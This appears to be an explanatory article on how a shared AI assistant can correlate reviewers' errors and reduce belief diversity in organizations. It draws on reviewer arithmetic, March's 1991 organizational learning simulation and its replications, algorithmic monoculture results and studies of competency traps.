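# How AI assistants may homogenize organizational beliefs and weaken error correction

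## Why organizations need disagreement to find their mistakes

People in many organizations now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, draft documents and review work. A shared assistant is an AI model that many members of one organization, or many organizations, use in this way. Researchers who study organizations, forecasting and AI safety have asked whether a shared assistant can make each person better at their job while making the group worse at finding its mistakes.

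Suppose a chemical company is about to fill a new storage tank, and five engineers must separately review and sign its safety document. Whoever sized the pressure relief valve wrongly assumed that the tank's contents would never get warmer than 40°C, which they will on a hot afternoon. Each engineer pastes the valve calculation into the company's AI assistant and asks whether it is sound, and the assistant says it is. One engineer had doubted the temperature assumption but now drops the doubt. All five sign, and the plant manager treats their signatures as five separate checks, even though all five engineers asked the same assistant.

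AI use at work is common by late 2026. In the US Census Bureau's biweekly survey, 24.6% of businesses used AI between September 21 and October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 40.7%, as Willison (2026) showed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* from the survey's October 22 release. Surveys of workers give higher figures. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported from the Real-Time Population Survey that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, though for only 6.3% of total work hours. These surveys don't measure how many colleagues put the same question to the same model, which is what matters to the plant manager.

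### Agreement on a truth and agreement on an error

Error correction is the process by which an organization notices that a belief or decision is wrong and changes it. It often starts with one person who believes something the others do not. Error correction therefore partly depends on belief diversity, meaning how much the members of a group differ in their beliefs about the same questions. For example, if all five engineers on a project believe that a valve is large enough, none of them has a reason to recheck the calculation.

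*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who take advice from several AI systems, draws on earlier research on advice to identify two ways that differences help. When someone combines independent judgments, their random errors tend to offset one another. People who know different things can also correct each other's biases. For example, an engineer who once worked at a desert site will look at the 40°C figure differently from one who did not.

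Homogenization is a reduction in the differences between people's beliefs, decisions or work, and it is not bad in itself. If the assistant had said that the valve was too small and all five engineers had believed it, their beliefs would have converged just as completely, and the company would have been safer. *More Isn't Always Better* lists lower confidence, weaker trust and confusion among the drawbacks of disagreement, and a company whose staff argued over every settled fact would get little done.

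Members of an organization can't tell from their agreement alone whether they are right. Something else has to show whether they are, such as a test, an inspector, an accident or a colleague who still disagrees. James March's 1991 simulation of how members and their organization learn from each other centers on the same problem, since its members learn from a common source that may be wrong.

Sign-off records do little to show why reviewers made the same error. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, modeled reviews by people and AI agents and found a two-reviewer case in which the public record is the same whether the reviewers made the error separately or one copied the other. Hiding reviewers' opinions from each other stops copying but doesn't prevent errors they would have shared anyway. The engineers at the chemical company already had that protection, because none of them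 saw a colleague's review, but what they had in common reached them through the assistant.

### The arithmetic of five reviewers

Suppose each of the five engineers, working alone, misses a flaw of this kind 20% of the time. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so one engineer missing a flaw doesn't make the others any more or less likely to miss it. The chance that all five miss it is then 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, which is about one flaw in 3,100.

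Now add a shared assistant that also misses 20% of flaws. On each flaw, each engineer adopts the assistant's verdict with probability one half and otherwise judges alone. When the assistant has missed the flaw, an engineer misses it in every case of adoption (50%) and in a fifth of the remaining cases (another 10%), so 60% of the time. All five then miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. When the assistant has caught the flaw, an engineer misses it only by judging alone and getting it wrong, which happens 10% of the time, and all five do so with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

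0.2 × 0.07776 + 0.8 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0156.

The chance that all five engineers miss the flaw is now about 1.6%, roughly 49 times what it was before. But each engineer still misses 20% of flaws (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2), so a manager who tested them one at a time would find no change.

The engineers' errors are now correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. Any two engineers miss the same flaw 8% of the time, where independence would give 4%, so the correlation is 0.25. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a formula from survey statistics to convert such a correlation into a number of independent opinions. For n reviewers whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). By this measure, the company's five reviewers, with a correlation of 0.25, provide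 only 2.5 independent opinions.

The same arithmetic also supports the strongest argument for the assistant. If it misses fewer mistakes than the engineers do, it lowers both each engineer's miss rate and their joint miss rate.

| Assistant's miss rate | Each engineer's miss rate | All five miss together |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20% | 0.032% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.78% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.39% |
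| 1% | 10.5% | 0.079% |
| 0.4% | 10.2% | 0.032% |

If the assistant misses 5% of flaws, every engineer who uses it does the job better, but flaws still get past the whole panel twelve times as often as they did with no assistant. The panel matches five independent reviewers only when the assistant misses about 0.4% of flaws, a fiftieth of the rate for an engineer working alone. An assistant may well be that reliable on narrow questions, such as whether a sum is right, and then sharing it does not weaken the review. In practice, though, most documents don't get five reviewers. A company that can spare only one lets through 20% of flaws, so a panel that lets through 1.6% is a great improvement, even if its members all consult the same assistant.

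*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result for hiring. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every buyer the same list. If both firms buy, the second firm must choose from a list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm's choice. Under the theorem's conditions, a separate ranking of equal accuracy would give the second firm a better hire on average. The paper shows that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally buy, even though their two hires would be better in total if neither bought it. This loss can occur without an unusual shock,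 but, as with the engineers, it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market where firms act on advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. A hiring market is more forgiving than a safety review, because a firm that misses the best candidate usually gets a decent one. There is no similar fallback when a review approves a valve that is too small.

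### What the example assumes

The figure of 49 depends on several assumptions, and some of them exaggerate the harm.

The most doubtful assumption is that people working alone err independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software engineering experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence predicts. Later theory explained that this happens because some inputs are hard for everybody. The same must be true of flaws in safety documents. Suppose three flaws in four are easy and an engineer misses each 10% of the time, while the fourth is hard and is missed 50% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, but five engineers with no assistant now all miss a flaw 0.78% of the time instead of 0.032%. If the assistant finds the same flaws easy and hard, adding it raises the joint miss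 rate to about 3.4%. That is a little over four times the rate without it, far less than the earlier figure of 49 times. A shared assistant does the most damage to groups that were diverse to begin with, and less to the many that were not.

Another assumption, by contrast, makes the example understate how often reviewers miss the same flaw. In the example, each engineer decides separately when to rely on the assistant, but real reviewers are more likely to rely on it for the same parts of a document, the ones none of them knows well. If all five adopt the assistant's verdict on the same half of the flaws, they miss a flaw together just over 10% of the time, and adding reviewers barely lowers that rate because the assistant's misses on that half get past everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe such a floor on shared misses using a model that reliability engineers apply to backup equipment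 with a common weak point. They conclude that a single reviewer who does not share the weak point can be worth more than any number who do. They chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them, so the result shows how a floor can arise but not how high it is in any real office. Adding a second AI model lowers the floor only to the extent that the two models' errors differ, and researchers have often found high correlations between models' errors.

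The assumption that each engineer adopts the assistant's verdict half the time is a guess, but it can be compared with experimental results. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first study, participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all puzzles, including those on which they didn't consult it, they adopted its answer about 50% of the time when it was right and about 42% of the time when it was wrong. If we use those two rates instead of one half, all five engineers miss the same flaw about 0.9% of the time, roughly 28 times the rate if they judged independently.

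But puzzles of this type have a tempting wrong answer, and the chatbot gave that answer with a confident explanation. People doing more ordinary checking may be better at resisting an AI's mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked rulings that courts make when a defendant does not respond. They followed some of the AI's incorrect recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and they were more accurate with the assistant than without it. The adoption rate that matters is how often people accept the AI's wrong verdicts, and it seems to vary a good deal with the task.

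The example also assumes that the assistant gives everyone the same verdict, which may not hold when reviewers ask different questions. It further assumes that one engineer who sees the flaw is enough to stop the document, but in many organizations a lone objector loses the argument. The example also ignores false alarms, though people will soon stop listening to a panel that raises too many.

### Similar work, similar beliefs, shared errors

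The engineers came to share an error. The common complaint that AI makes everybody the same is broader, and evidence for it does not establish that AI leads people to share an error. The research addresses three separate questions.

One is whether AI use makes what people produce or decide more alike. Researchers can study this by comparing texts, ideas or choices, and it is the easiest of the three to measure. But similar output may not reflect similar beliefs. Two engineers who use an assistant to polish their reports could hand in nearly identical paragraphs and still disagree about the valve.

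Testing whether the likeness extends to beliefs requires asking people what they think is true, preferably after they have closed the assistant. Shaw and Nave came close to this by measuring confidence. Participants who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They seem to have adopted the answers as their own. However, the measure concerns puzzles they had solved minutes earlier, so it does not show whether the belief would last a week or survive a conversation with a colleague.

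The most important question for safety is whether shared errors survive. To study this, a researcher needs a group, a known right answer and enough time for someone to object. A group whose members all share a false belief may still correct it if a test fails or a customer complains, while private doubts may lead to no correction if the doubters keep quiet.

Errors that AI models share may not spread to people's judgments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three companies' models made strongly correlated errors on forecasting questions, and then looked for traces of those errors in human forecasts on Metaculus, a site where people estimate the chances of future events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved toward what the models would have predicted. But they also moved toward the actual outcomes,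 and after Spiro accounted for that, there was no significant remaining shift toward the models' predictions.

The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after February 1, 2023, when few people could have had much practice with a chatbot. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer, since their combined forecasts were far more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts.

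## March's 1991 simulation of learning between members and their organization

James March, who taught at Stanford's business school, built a computer simulation in which a group's shared errors can persist or be corrected. He used it in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) to study how organizations should divide their effort between exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the refinement and use of what they already know. In the simulation, people who adopt their organization's beliefs quickly soon know more, but the organization ends up knowing less, because it can learn only from members who disagree with it and fast learners stop disagreeing early.

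### How the simulation works

The simulated world is a list of m questions, each with a right answer of either 1 or −1, drawn at random. The organization has n members. On each question, a member believes 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. At the start, each of the three is equally likely. On average, a member therefore starts out right on a third of the questions, wrong on a third and undecided on the rest.

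The organization also has its own beliefs, expressed in its rules, documents and customs, and March called these the organizational code. The code starts at 0 on every question, meaning it holds no belief yet. For the chemical company in the earlier example, one question might be whether the storage tank can get warmer than 40°C, and the code's answer would be the one in the company's design manual.

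In every period, members learn from the code. Where the code's belief is nonzero and differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p1, the socialization rate. Where the code's belief is 0, members keep their own.

The code also learns from members in every period, but only from those who are right about more questions than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code on a question, it may switch to their view. The probability that it stays unchanged is

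(1 − p2)ᵏ

where p2 is the code learning rate and k is the number of better-informed members who differ from the code on that question minus the number who don't. Suppose five engineers know more than the design manual, and four of them think it is wrong about the tank. Then k is 4 − 1 = 3. With p2 at 0.5, the manual stays as it is with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so it changes with probability 0.875. If only three of the five thought it was wrong, k would be 1 and the chance of a change would be 0.5.

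Nobody in the simulation checks beliefs against the world, and members don't talk to each other. Members and the organizational code copy beliefs from each other, mistakes included, but the code copies only from the better-informed members.

March's simulation had 30 questions and 50 members, and he ran each setting 80 times. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt it with 10,000 runs per setting. They found that after two periods, before any member has learned from the code, the code is right on about 40% of the questions, or 12 out of 30. By luck alone, about 8 of the 50 members will be right on more than 12. Those eight are right on about 14 questions on average, wrong on about 8 and undecided on about 8, so on any given question their majority is more likely to be right than wrong. The code improves by following them, and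 it ends up better informed than any member was at the start. The best of 50 members typically begins with about 16 right answers, or 53%, whereas the code in Chanda and colleagues' runs finished above 70%.

### Why slow learners help

Every change in the simulation removes a difference between a member and the code. Eventually everyone agrees with the code on every question, and after that no beliefs change, even false ones. The learning rates affect how soon this happens and how accurate the final beliefs are.

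March found that final beliefs were more accurate when members learned slowly. The best result "by far" came from a code that learned fast from members who learned slowly. When members learned fast, a code that learned slowly did better than one that learned fast. The vertical axis of March's plot of final knowledge runs from 0.70 to 1.00, so even the worst combinations were much more accurate than guessing.

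Suppose the code has a wrong answer and 17 of the 50 members still believe the right one. If the code stays fixed and p1 is 0.1, each of the 17 has a 90% chance of keeping that belief in any period, so about 6 (17 × 0.9¹⁰) still dissent after ten periods. If p1 is 0.9, fewer than two dissenters remain after one period and practically none after ten. Six dissenters may be enough to correct the code, because it follows the majority of its better-informed members, not the majority of all members. Once no dissenters remain, the code can never be corrected.

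Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, turned this race into a formula by cutting the simulation down to a single question. Suppose the code is wrong and only one member is right. In each period the code adopts that member's belief with probability q, which plays the part of p2. If it doesn't, the member gives in to the code with probability p, which plays the part of p1. Otherwise they try again in the next period. The probability that the truth wins in the end is

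q / (p + q − pq)

which gives the following values.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members learn slowly (p = 0.1) | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| Members learn at a middling rate (p = 0.5) | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| Members learn fast (p = 0.9) | 11% | 53% | 91% |

Jo's explanation is that learning quickly from a correct code only brings members sooner to a truth they would have reached anyway, while learning quickly from a wrong code leaves no one who could correct it.

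Jo's formula differs from March's results in one respect. In the formula, a code that learns faster is always better, but March found that it is worse when members also learn fast. This is probably because Jo's formula covers only one question, so anyone better informed than the code must be right about it. In March's model, members who are better informed than the code are still wrong about many things, and a fast code copies those mistakes too.

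Only some members of an organization need to learn slowly. March also simulated populations in which some members learned at a rate of 0.9 and the rest at 0.1. For any given average rate, these mixed populations ended up with more accurate beliefs than populations in which everyone learned at that average. The earlier example of 17 dissenters shows why. If they all learn at 0.5, an average of 0.02 of them are left after ten periods. If half learn at 0.9 and half at 0.1, about 3 are left. Jo's equations for two members who know the truth give a similar result. With q at 0.5, the truth wins 76% of the time if both learn at 0.5, and 91% of the time if one learns at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

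Before the simulation reached its final state, the slow members contributed most of the improvement while the fast members got most of the benefit. March pointed out that no individual has an obvious reason to learn slowly when everyone else is learning fast. An engineer who works everything out by hand before looking at the manual will finish fewer documents than the others, and the others will be the ones who use the better manual that results.

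Learning can also be too slow. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, noticed that March had left out both ends of the range of p1. When they included those values, they found a best rate of learning, below which the organization often got stuck. In the extreme case where members never learn, they can't improve, so once the code overtakes the best of them it has nobody left to learn from.

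Stubbornness can have much the same effect as slow learning. If members of a simulated organization ignore all contrary views on a small, random share of the questions, dissent lasts longer and the code can end up more accurate. In a large organization, which already has plenty of variety, a little stubbornness can do more harm than good.

### Newcomers and a changing world

March then relaxed the assumptions that the 50 members and the 30 facts stay the same. In the version with turnover, each member leaves in any period with probability p3 and is replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace. Even so, when members learned fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods, because experienced members mostly know what the code already contains, while a recruit sometimes knows something it lacks. When members learned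 slowly, they already disagreed enough, and turnover only made the code less accurate.

In the version with a changing world, each right answer flips with probability p4 in every period. Once all members agree, the organization can't adapt to these changes, because no member holds a different belief for the code to learn from. March set p4 at 0.02 and both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then declined to 0, which here presumably means as many right answers as wrong ones. A code that stops changing when it is right about 85% of the questions will be right about only 55% of them fifty periods later. With p3 at 0.1, about five of the 50 members left each period, and the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

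Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, worked from March's own program to find the best rate of turnover. In a stable world it was around 1% per period, which raised knowledge by 8% on average compared with no turnover. In a changing world the gain was 42%. Turnover also reversed the finding about slow learners. Once it passed about 3% per period in the stable world, or 10% in the changing one, organizations whose members learned fast did better than those whose members learned slowly, because new people brought in enough variety for fast learning to put to use.

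These percentages don't translate into annual staff turnover, because a period in the simulation has no fixed length. But real organizations probably do need more newcomers when the world changes faster. In the model, Jo derived this relationship exactly for an organization with one member and both learning rates at 0.5. When the chance of a new right answer being drawn each period rises from 2% to 10%, the best replacement rate rises from about 14% to about 26%.

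Rodan also tried to add variety by letting members experiment, which meant swapping a belief for a random one. This helped in moderation, even though most such swaps are for the worse. It stopped helping when members could experiment only on questions where the code had no belief. With fast learners, the code soon had a belief on nearly every question, so the rule allowed only about one attempt in 150. In a changing world, only unrestricted experiments sustained learning. Rodan suggested that organizations ask people to rediscover, from scratch, things that everyone believes they already know. Walker (2018), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, also found a little random experimentation useful in a related simulation, and preferable to turnover as a source of new beliefs.

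### Where a shared assistant would fit

March's simulation contains no AI, so everything in this part is interpretation. Kane and Alavi (2005), in *Information Technology and Organizational Learning*, extended the simulation to cover learning through information technology. According to Chanda and colleagues, a later version of that work found that email, groupware and repositories of best practices each affected learning differently. In the simulation, a shared assistant could plausibly change how fast members adopt the code, what they believe at the start, or how fast the code learns from them.

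An assistant might answer questions from a company's own manuals and records. Employees would get the official answer in seconds instead of having to look for it, so they would probably adopt more of it, raising p1. This case is the closest to the worry about shared assistants. People's work improves at first, because the code in March's simulation is consistently more accurate than the average member. The harm comes later, when the code is wrong about something and nobody remembers thinking otherwise. In Jo's formula with q at 0.5, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the chance that a lone correct member prevails from 91% to 53%.

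A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT doesn't contain the company's code, so it fits p1 less well. It may instead make members' starting beliefs alike, since people often ask it about a subject before they have formed a view. In an extreme case, all 50 members would begin with the assistant's answers to all 30 questions, 24 of them right. The code would soon copy those answers. Everyone would then agree, so the organization would remain 80% accurate permanently.

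That could be a loss or a gain, depending on how accurate the organization would have become by itself. In Rodan's stable world without turnover, final knowledge was between 0.7 and 0.82 on a scale that subtracts wrong beliefs from right ones. If everyone had an opinion on everything by then, they were right on 85% to 91% of the questions. So an assistant right 80% of the time would make such an organization better off for the first several periods but worse off in the end. An assistant right 95% of the time would make it better off from the start, as long as the world stayed the same.

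If the world changes, identical starting beliefs also make turnover less helpful. Turnover helped March's simulated organization adapt because the recruits' beliefs were unrelated to the code. March warned that recruits closer to the code would be much less useful for exploration. If job applicants everywhere consult the same assistant, a company could replace half its staff and hear the same answers from the new people.

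Chanda and colleagues tested what happens when starting beliefs are poor but not identical. They took March's population and replaced a random 15% of each member's beliefs with wrong ones, choosing the questions separately for each member. Members were then wrong about 43% of the questions, up from 33%. This small change had a large effect because the code follows majorities, and when each person is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of 50 people is wrong nearly every time. After two periods the code was wrong about 84% of the questions and right about only 7%.

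In that organization, a population of mostly fast learners ended up with about 35% of the questions right, against 17% for mostly slow learners. Slow learners spent longer exposed to a very bad code and lost more of what they knew, while the code was so inaccurate that even badly informed members could still influence it. Fast learners began to do better than slow ones once roughly 10% of starting beliefs had been overwritten. March's advice in favor of slow learning therefore depends on people not starting out wrong in the same direction. An assistant that misleads many employees about the same questions could violate that condition, and then adopting the official view more slowly would not protect them.

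Some assistants may learn from the staff who use them, for example if the company regularly adds its engineers' corrections to the assistant's instructions and reference documents. Such an assistant raises p2, the rate at which the code learns. March's simulated organizations did best when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt its beliefs, so an assistant that collected what people knew without pressing its own answers on them could make an organization considerably better at correcting errors.

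But a tool that collects knowledge well usually distributes it well too. Suppose an assistant raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 but also raises p from 0.1 to 0.9. According to Jo's formula, the chance that a lone correct member prevails stays at 91%. March's results for 30 questions suggest something worse, since a fast-learning code was a disadvantage when members also learned fast. The benefit of a high p2 also seems fragile, because a faster code can end up less accurate in versions of the simulation where members learn from their neighbors as well as from the code.

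Later researchers have added a machine learner to the simulated organization as a separate participant, so they do not have to represent an assistant using March's original parameters.

### How the code knows whom to copy

No one in March's simulation can observe reality, but the program contains the correct answers and uses them in each period to pick out the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the organizational code's. All true information enters the organization through this selection. Without it, the code would copy the majority of a group whose beliefs are random.

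Real organizations have to make this selection themselves, through promotions, performance reviews, audits and accident investigations, and they make mistakes. Rodan tested several of these mistakes, including choosing which members influenced the code by seniority rather than knowledge. In a stable world this did little harm as long as knowledge still counted some of the time, because long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code. But when seniority was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing. In a changing world, every increase in the weight given to seniority made learning worse.

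Rodan also varied the standard for joining the influential group, setting it above and below March's rule that a member had to know more than the code. In a stable world, the best standard was just below the code's level of knowledge. In a changing world, it was slightly above, and learning collapsed if the group admitted people who knew no more than the code. Judging people on recent performance also helped. If old successes counted as much as new ones, the organization learned nothing, even in the stable world.

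These results bear on a shared assistant in two ways, although Rodan did not study one. An assistant that learns from everybody's corrections, regardless of who is usually right, resembles an organization with no standard for influence. It would pick up common beliefs, which are the ones it least needs to learn. An assistant may also make it harder to tell who is well informed. If all five engineers at the chemical company submit calculations that the assistant has checked and polished, their manager has little basis for deciding whose doubts about the tank to take seriously. The simulation can't show whether this happens in practice.

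March's simulation assumes that nobody can observe reality, which is too pessimistic for many jobs. Engineers, for example, can measure the temperature of a tank. An organization that regularly tests its beliefs can correct them even if nobody disagreed beforehand, so it can tolerate more agreement than the simulated organization could. The simulation is a better guide to questions on which evidence arrives late or not at all, such as whether a rare kind of accident is possible.

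March's members also never learn from each other, although people in almost any workplace do. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from one another and gave each a location, so some colleagues were nearby and others distant. They also included tacit knowledge, which people can pass on in person but can't write into the code. As Walker describes the results, learning only from nearby colleagues preserved differences in beliefs, while unrestricted learning from distant ones strongly homogenized beliefs and made the code redundant. Conversely, Chanda and colleagues quote the finding that distant search becomes redundant if the code already carries knowledge between people who are far apart.

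An assistant that everyone can consult may work like learning at a distance, since it gives each employee access to knowledge from anywhere in the company. If so, it would matter more in a firm made up of separate groups that have each found their own way of doing things than in one where a good central manual or a habit of calling colleagues in other offices has already made beliefs converge. Researchers have studied such semi-isolated groups as a safeguard against such convergence.

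### Whether the results can be reproduced

March did not publish the program, and the article leaves some steps open to interpretation. Mitomi, in *R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model*, called the original formulation vague and had to write a new program from another researcher's mathematical notation. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, compared March's program with the article and found that the two did not fully match. Chanda and colleagues also obtained the program and found steps that the article doesn't mention. They argued that these steps conflict with the article's assumptions and should be dropped.

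March's article and Rodan's formula, for example, define k differently. March's article takes the number of better-informed members who differ from the code and subtracts the number who don't. Rodan's formula uses the size of the gap between the number who believe 1 and the number who believe −1. Suppose the code has no opinion yet, and of 50 better-informed members 17 believe 1, 17 believe −1 and 16 are undecided. March's definition gives a k of 34 − 16 = 18, so the code is almost certain to change, although it isn't clear to what. Rodan's gives a k of 0, so the code stays as it is.

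The main results do not seem to depend on such details. Chanda and colleagues, who worked from the published description, got slightly different numbers but also found that slower learners led to a more accurate code and that mixed populations did better than uniform ones. Jo reached similar conclusions by algebra. The weak points are the conditions that March held fixed, especially the quality of members' starting beliefs and the effortless, error-free selection of better-informed members.

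### Several organizations in competition

March's article also contains a smaller, less discussed model of competition between organizations. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a bell curve with some average and spread. With only one rival, a higher average always improves the chance of winning. As the number of rivals grows, the spread matters more, because winning requires exceptionally high performance.

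March applied this to computers. Where technology mainly makes an organization faster, it should help. But technology that provides more data and more detailed analysis often makes decisions more reliable without making them much better on average. An organization that adopts it becomes less likely to finish last, but may also become less likely to finish first.

Suppose a firm has 100 rivals whose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that the best rival will typically score about 2.5. If the firm is exactly like its rivals, it has a 0.6% chance of beating that score. Now suppose it adopts an assistant that raises its average to 0.25 but reduces its standard deviation to 0.7. Its chance of scoring above 2.5 falls to less than 0.07%. Its chance of scoring below −2.5 falls much further, from 0.6% to about 0.004%.

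Which of these changes matters depends on the business. A company looking for a new drug may care mostly about the chance of an outstanding result, so the assistant would be a bad choice for it. The chemical company would be right to accept the assistant, because it doesn't need an outstanding relief valve and a bad one can kill people. However, March's calculation assumes that competitors' results are independent. If all 101 firms used the same assistant, one mistake in it could push many of them toward the bottom at once.

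## Competency traps in firms and in AI-assisted work

Real workers get better at what they practice, which March's simulation of belief exchange leaves out, and this gives organizations another way to get stuck. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) used the term "competency trap" for what happens when good results with an inferior method lead an organization to use it more and grow more skilled at it. The organization then never gets enough practice with a superior method to make that one worth using. This can happen even if everybody in the organization knows the other method exists.

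### How practice keeps out a better method

Suppose the chemical company's engineers size relief valves with an old spreadsheet, although simulation software would give better designs once they knew it well. Let the value of each job be the method's potential multiplied by the engineers' skill at it. The spreadsheet has a potential of 10 and their skill at it is 0.8, so each job is worth 8. The software has a potential of 15, but their skill at it is only 0.4, so each job is worth 6. Each use of a method closes a tenth of the gap between their skill at it and a perfect 1.

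| Earlier uses of each method | Payoff with the spreadsheet | Payoff with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 13.9 |

After four uses of each, the software would be ahead. But engineers who always pick the method with the better payoff today will use the spreadsheet for the first job, which raises its payoff to 8.2 and leaves the software's at 6. They will choose the spreadsheet for every later job too, and its lead will keep growing.

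Switching at the start would leave the engineers about 4 behind after the first four jobs, but ahead by the end of the eighth. If they first did 20 jobs with the spreadsheet, they would need 14 with the software to come out ahead. Staying with the spreadsheet can therefore be the better choice, as it is for a company with only five valves left to size.

Levitt and March noted that an organization is unlikely to stay with an old method if the new one has much more potential. In the example, software with a potential above 20 would do better than the spreadsheet on the first job, so the engineers would switch at once. After 20 jobs with the spreadsheet, they would switch at once only if the software's potential were above 24.

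The speed of learning can raise or lower the risk. If each use of the software closed three tenths of the skill gap, the second job done with it would be worth 8.7, and a short trial would show its value. But choosing between methods quickly makes a wrong choice more likely. Engineers who tried each method once would keep the spreadsheet, while those who tried each five times would see the software do better on the fifth try.

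*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) explains why learning from experience tends to favor familiar methods. Refining a familiar method brings benefits that are more certain, arrive sooner, and appear closer to where the work is done, whereas the benefits of a new method may come years later or in another department. Experience also contains too few failures. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often and become overconfident. The paper gives the example of nuclear safety engineers, who almost never see a major accident and so are likely to overestimate their plants' safety.

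They also argued that learning in one part of an organization reduces the pressure to learn in another. When junior staff find ways around a bad policy, their managers have less reason to change it. The same could happen with a shared assistant. If engineers learn to fix its usual mistakes by hand and don't complain, the company has less reason to replace it.

A company can also fall into the opposite trap. New methods usually give poor results at first, so a company may drop one after a bad start, adopt another that also starts badly, and never become good at any of them. A company that changes its AI tools every few months could fall into this trap.

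### Airlines, trucking companies and Polaroid

The US government deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, ending controls on prices and on which companies could enter. This let researchers see what successful firms do when their business suddenly changes. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before and five years after the change. They measured earlier success by each firm's return on sales compared with its industry. They counted a firm as persistent if seven of its financial and operating ratios, such as marketing expenses per mile for airlines, varied little in the five years after deregulation.

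Firms that had been more successful persisted more. For each standard deviation of earlier success, persistence was 0.83 standard deviations higher among airlines and 0.24 higher among trucking companies. More persistent firms also lost more ground to the rest of their industry. For each standard deviation of persistence, performance dropped by 0.82 standard deviations among airlines and 0.13 among trucking companies, though the trucking result was only marginally significant.

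The firms did not choose when deregulation came, which makes the study more convincing than a comparison of firms that chose when to change. But the study probably overstates the harm from persistence. The most profitable firms had the most room to decline, and the analysis of falling performance did not adjust for their earlier profitability. The measure of persistence is also crude, since a firm that changed everything within weeks of deregulation and then held steady would count as persistent. Still, Audia and colleagues cite earlier studies of railroads, savings and loan companies and liberal arts colleges in which organizations that kept their old strategies after a major change also did worse.

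They then ran an experiment in which 168 business students each managed a simulated cell phone company for 13 rounds. They randomly gave the students more or less detailed advice about which strategies would work, so some did much better than others in the first eight rounds. Then the simulated government deregulated the market. Until then, the winning strategy had been to keep increasing advertising and the sales force, but now price cuts and alliances worked better. Students from the more successful groups stuck to the old strategy more, and those who stuck to it lost more profit.

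The experiment is better evidence of cause than the study of firms because its assignment was random. However, the successful students had also received more advice in favor of the old strategy, so they may have persisted because they trusted the advice rather than because they had succeeded. That possibility is just as worrying for a shared assistant, because the advice was good when the students got it and many kept following it after it stopped being good.

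The students could also buy information from executives who had supported their character's ideas in the past or from executives who had questioned them. Success seems to have made students less interested in disagreement. Successful students bought about as much information in total as the others but less from the critics, and students who consulted critics less were more likely to keep the old strategy.

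Neither study measured skill at a particular method, so neither isolates the mechanism in the spreadsheet example. The experiment suggests that confidence and high goals can keep people using an old strategy even if they could easily learn the new one.

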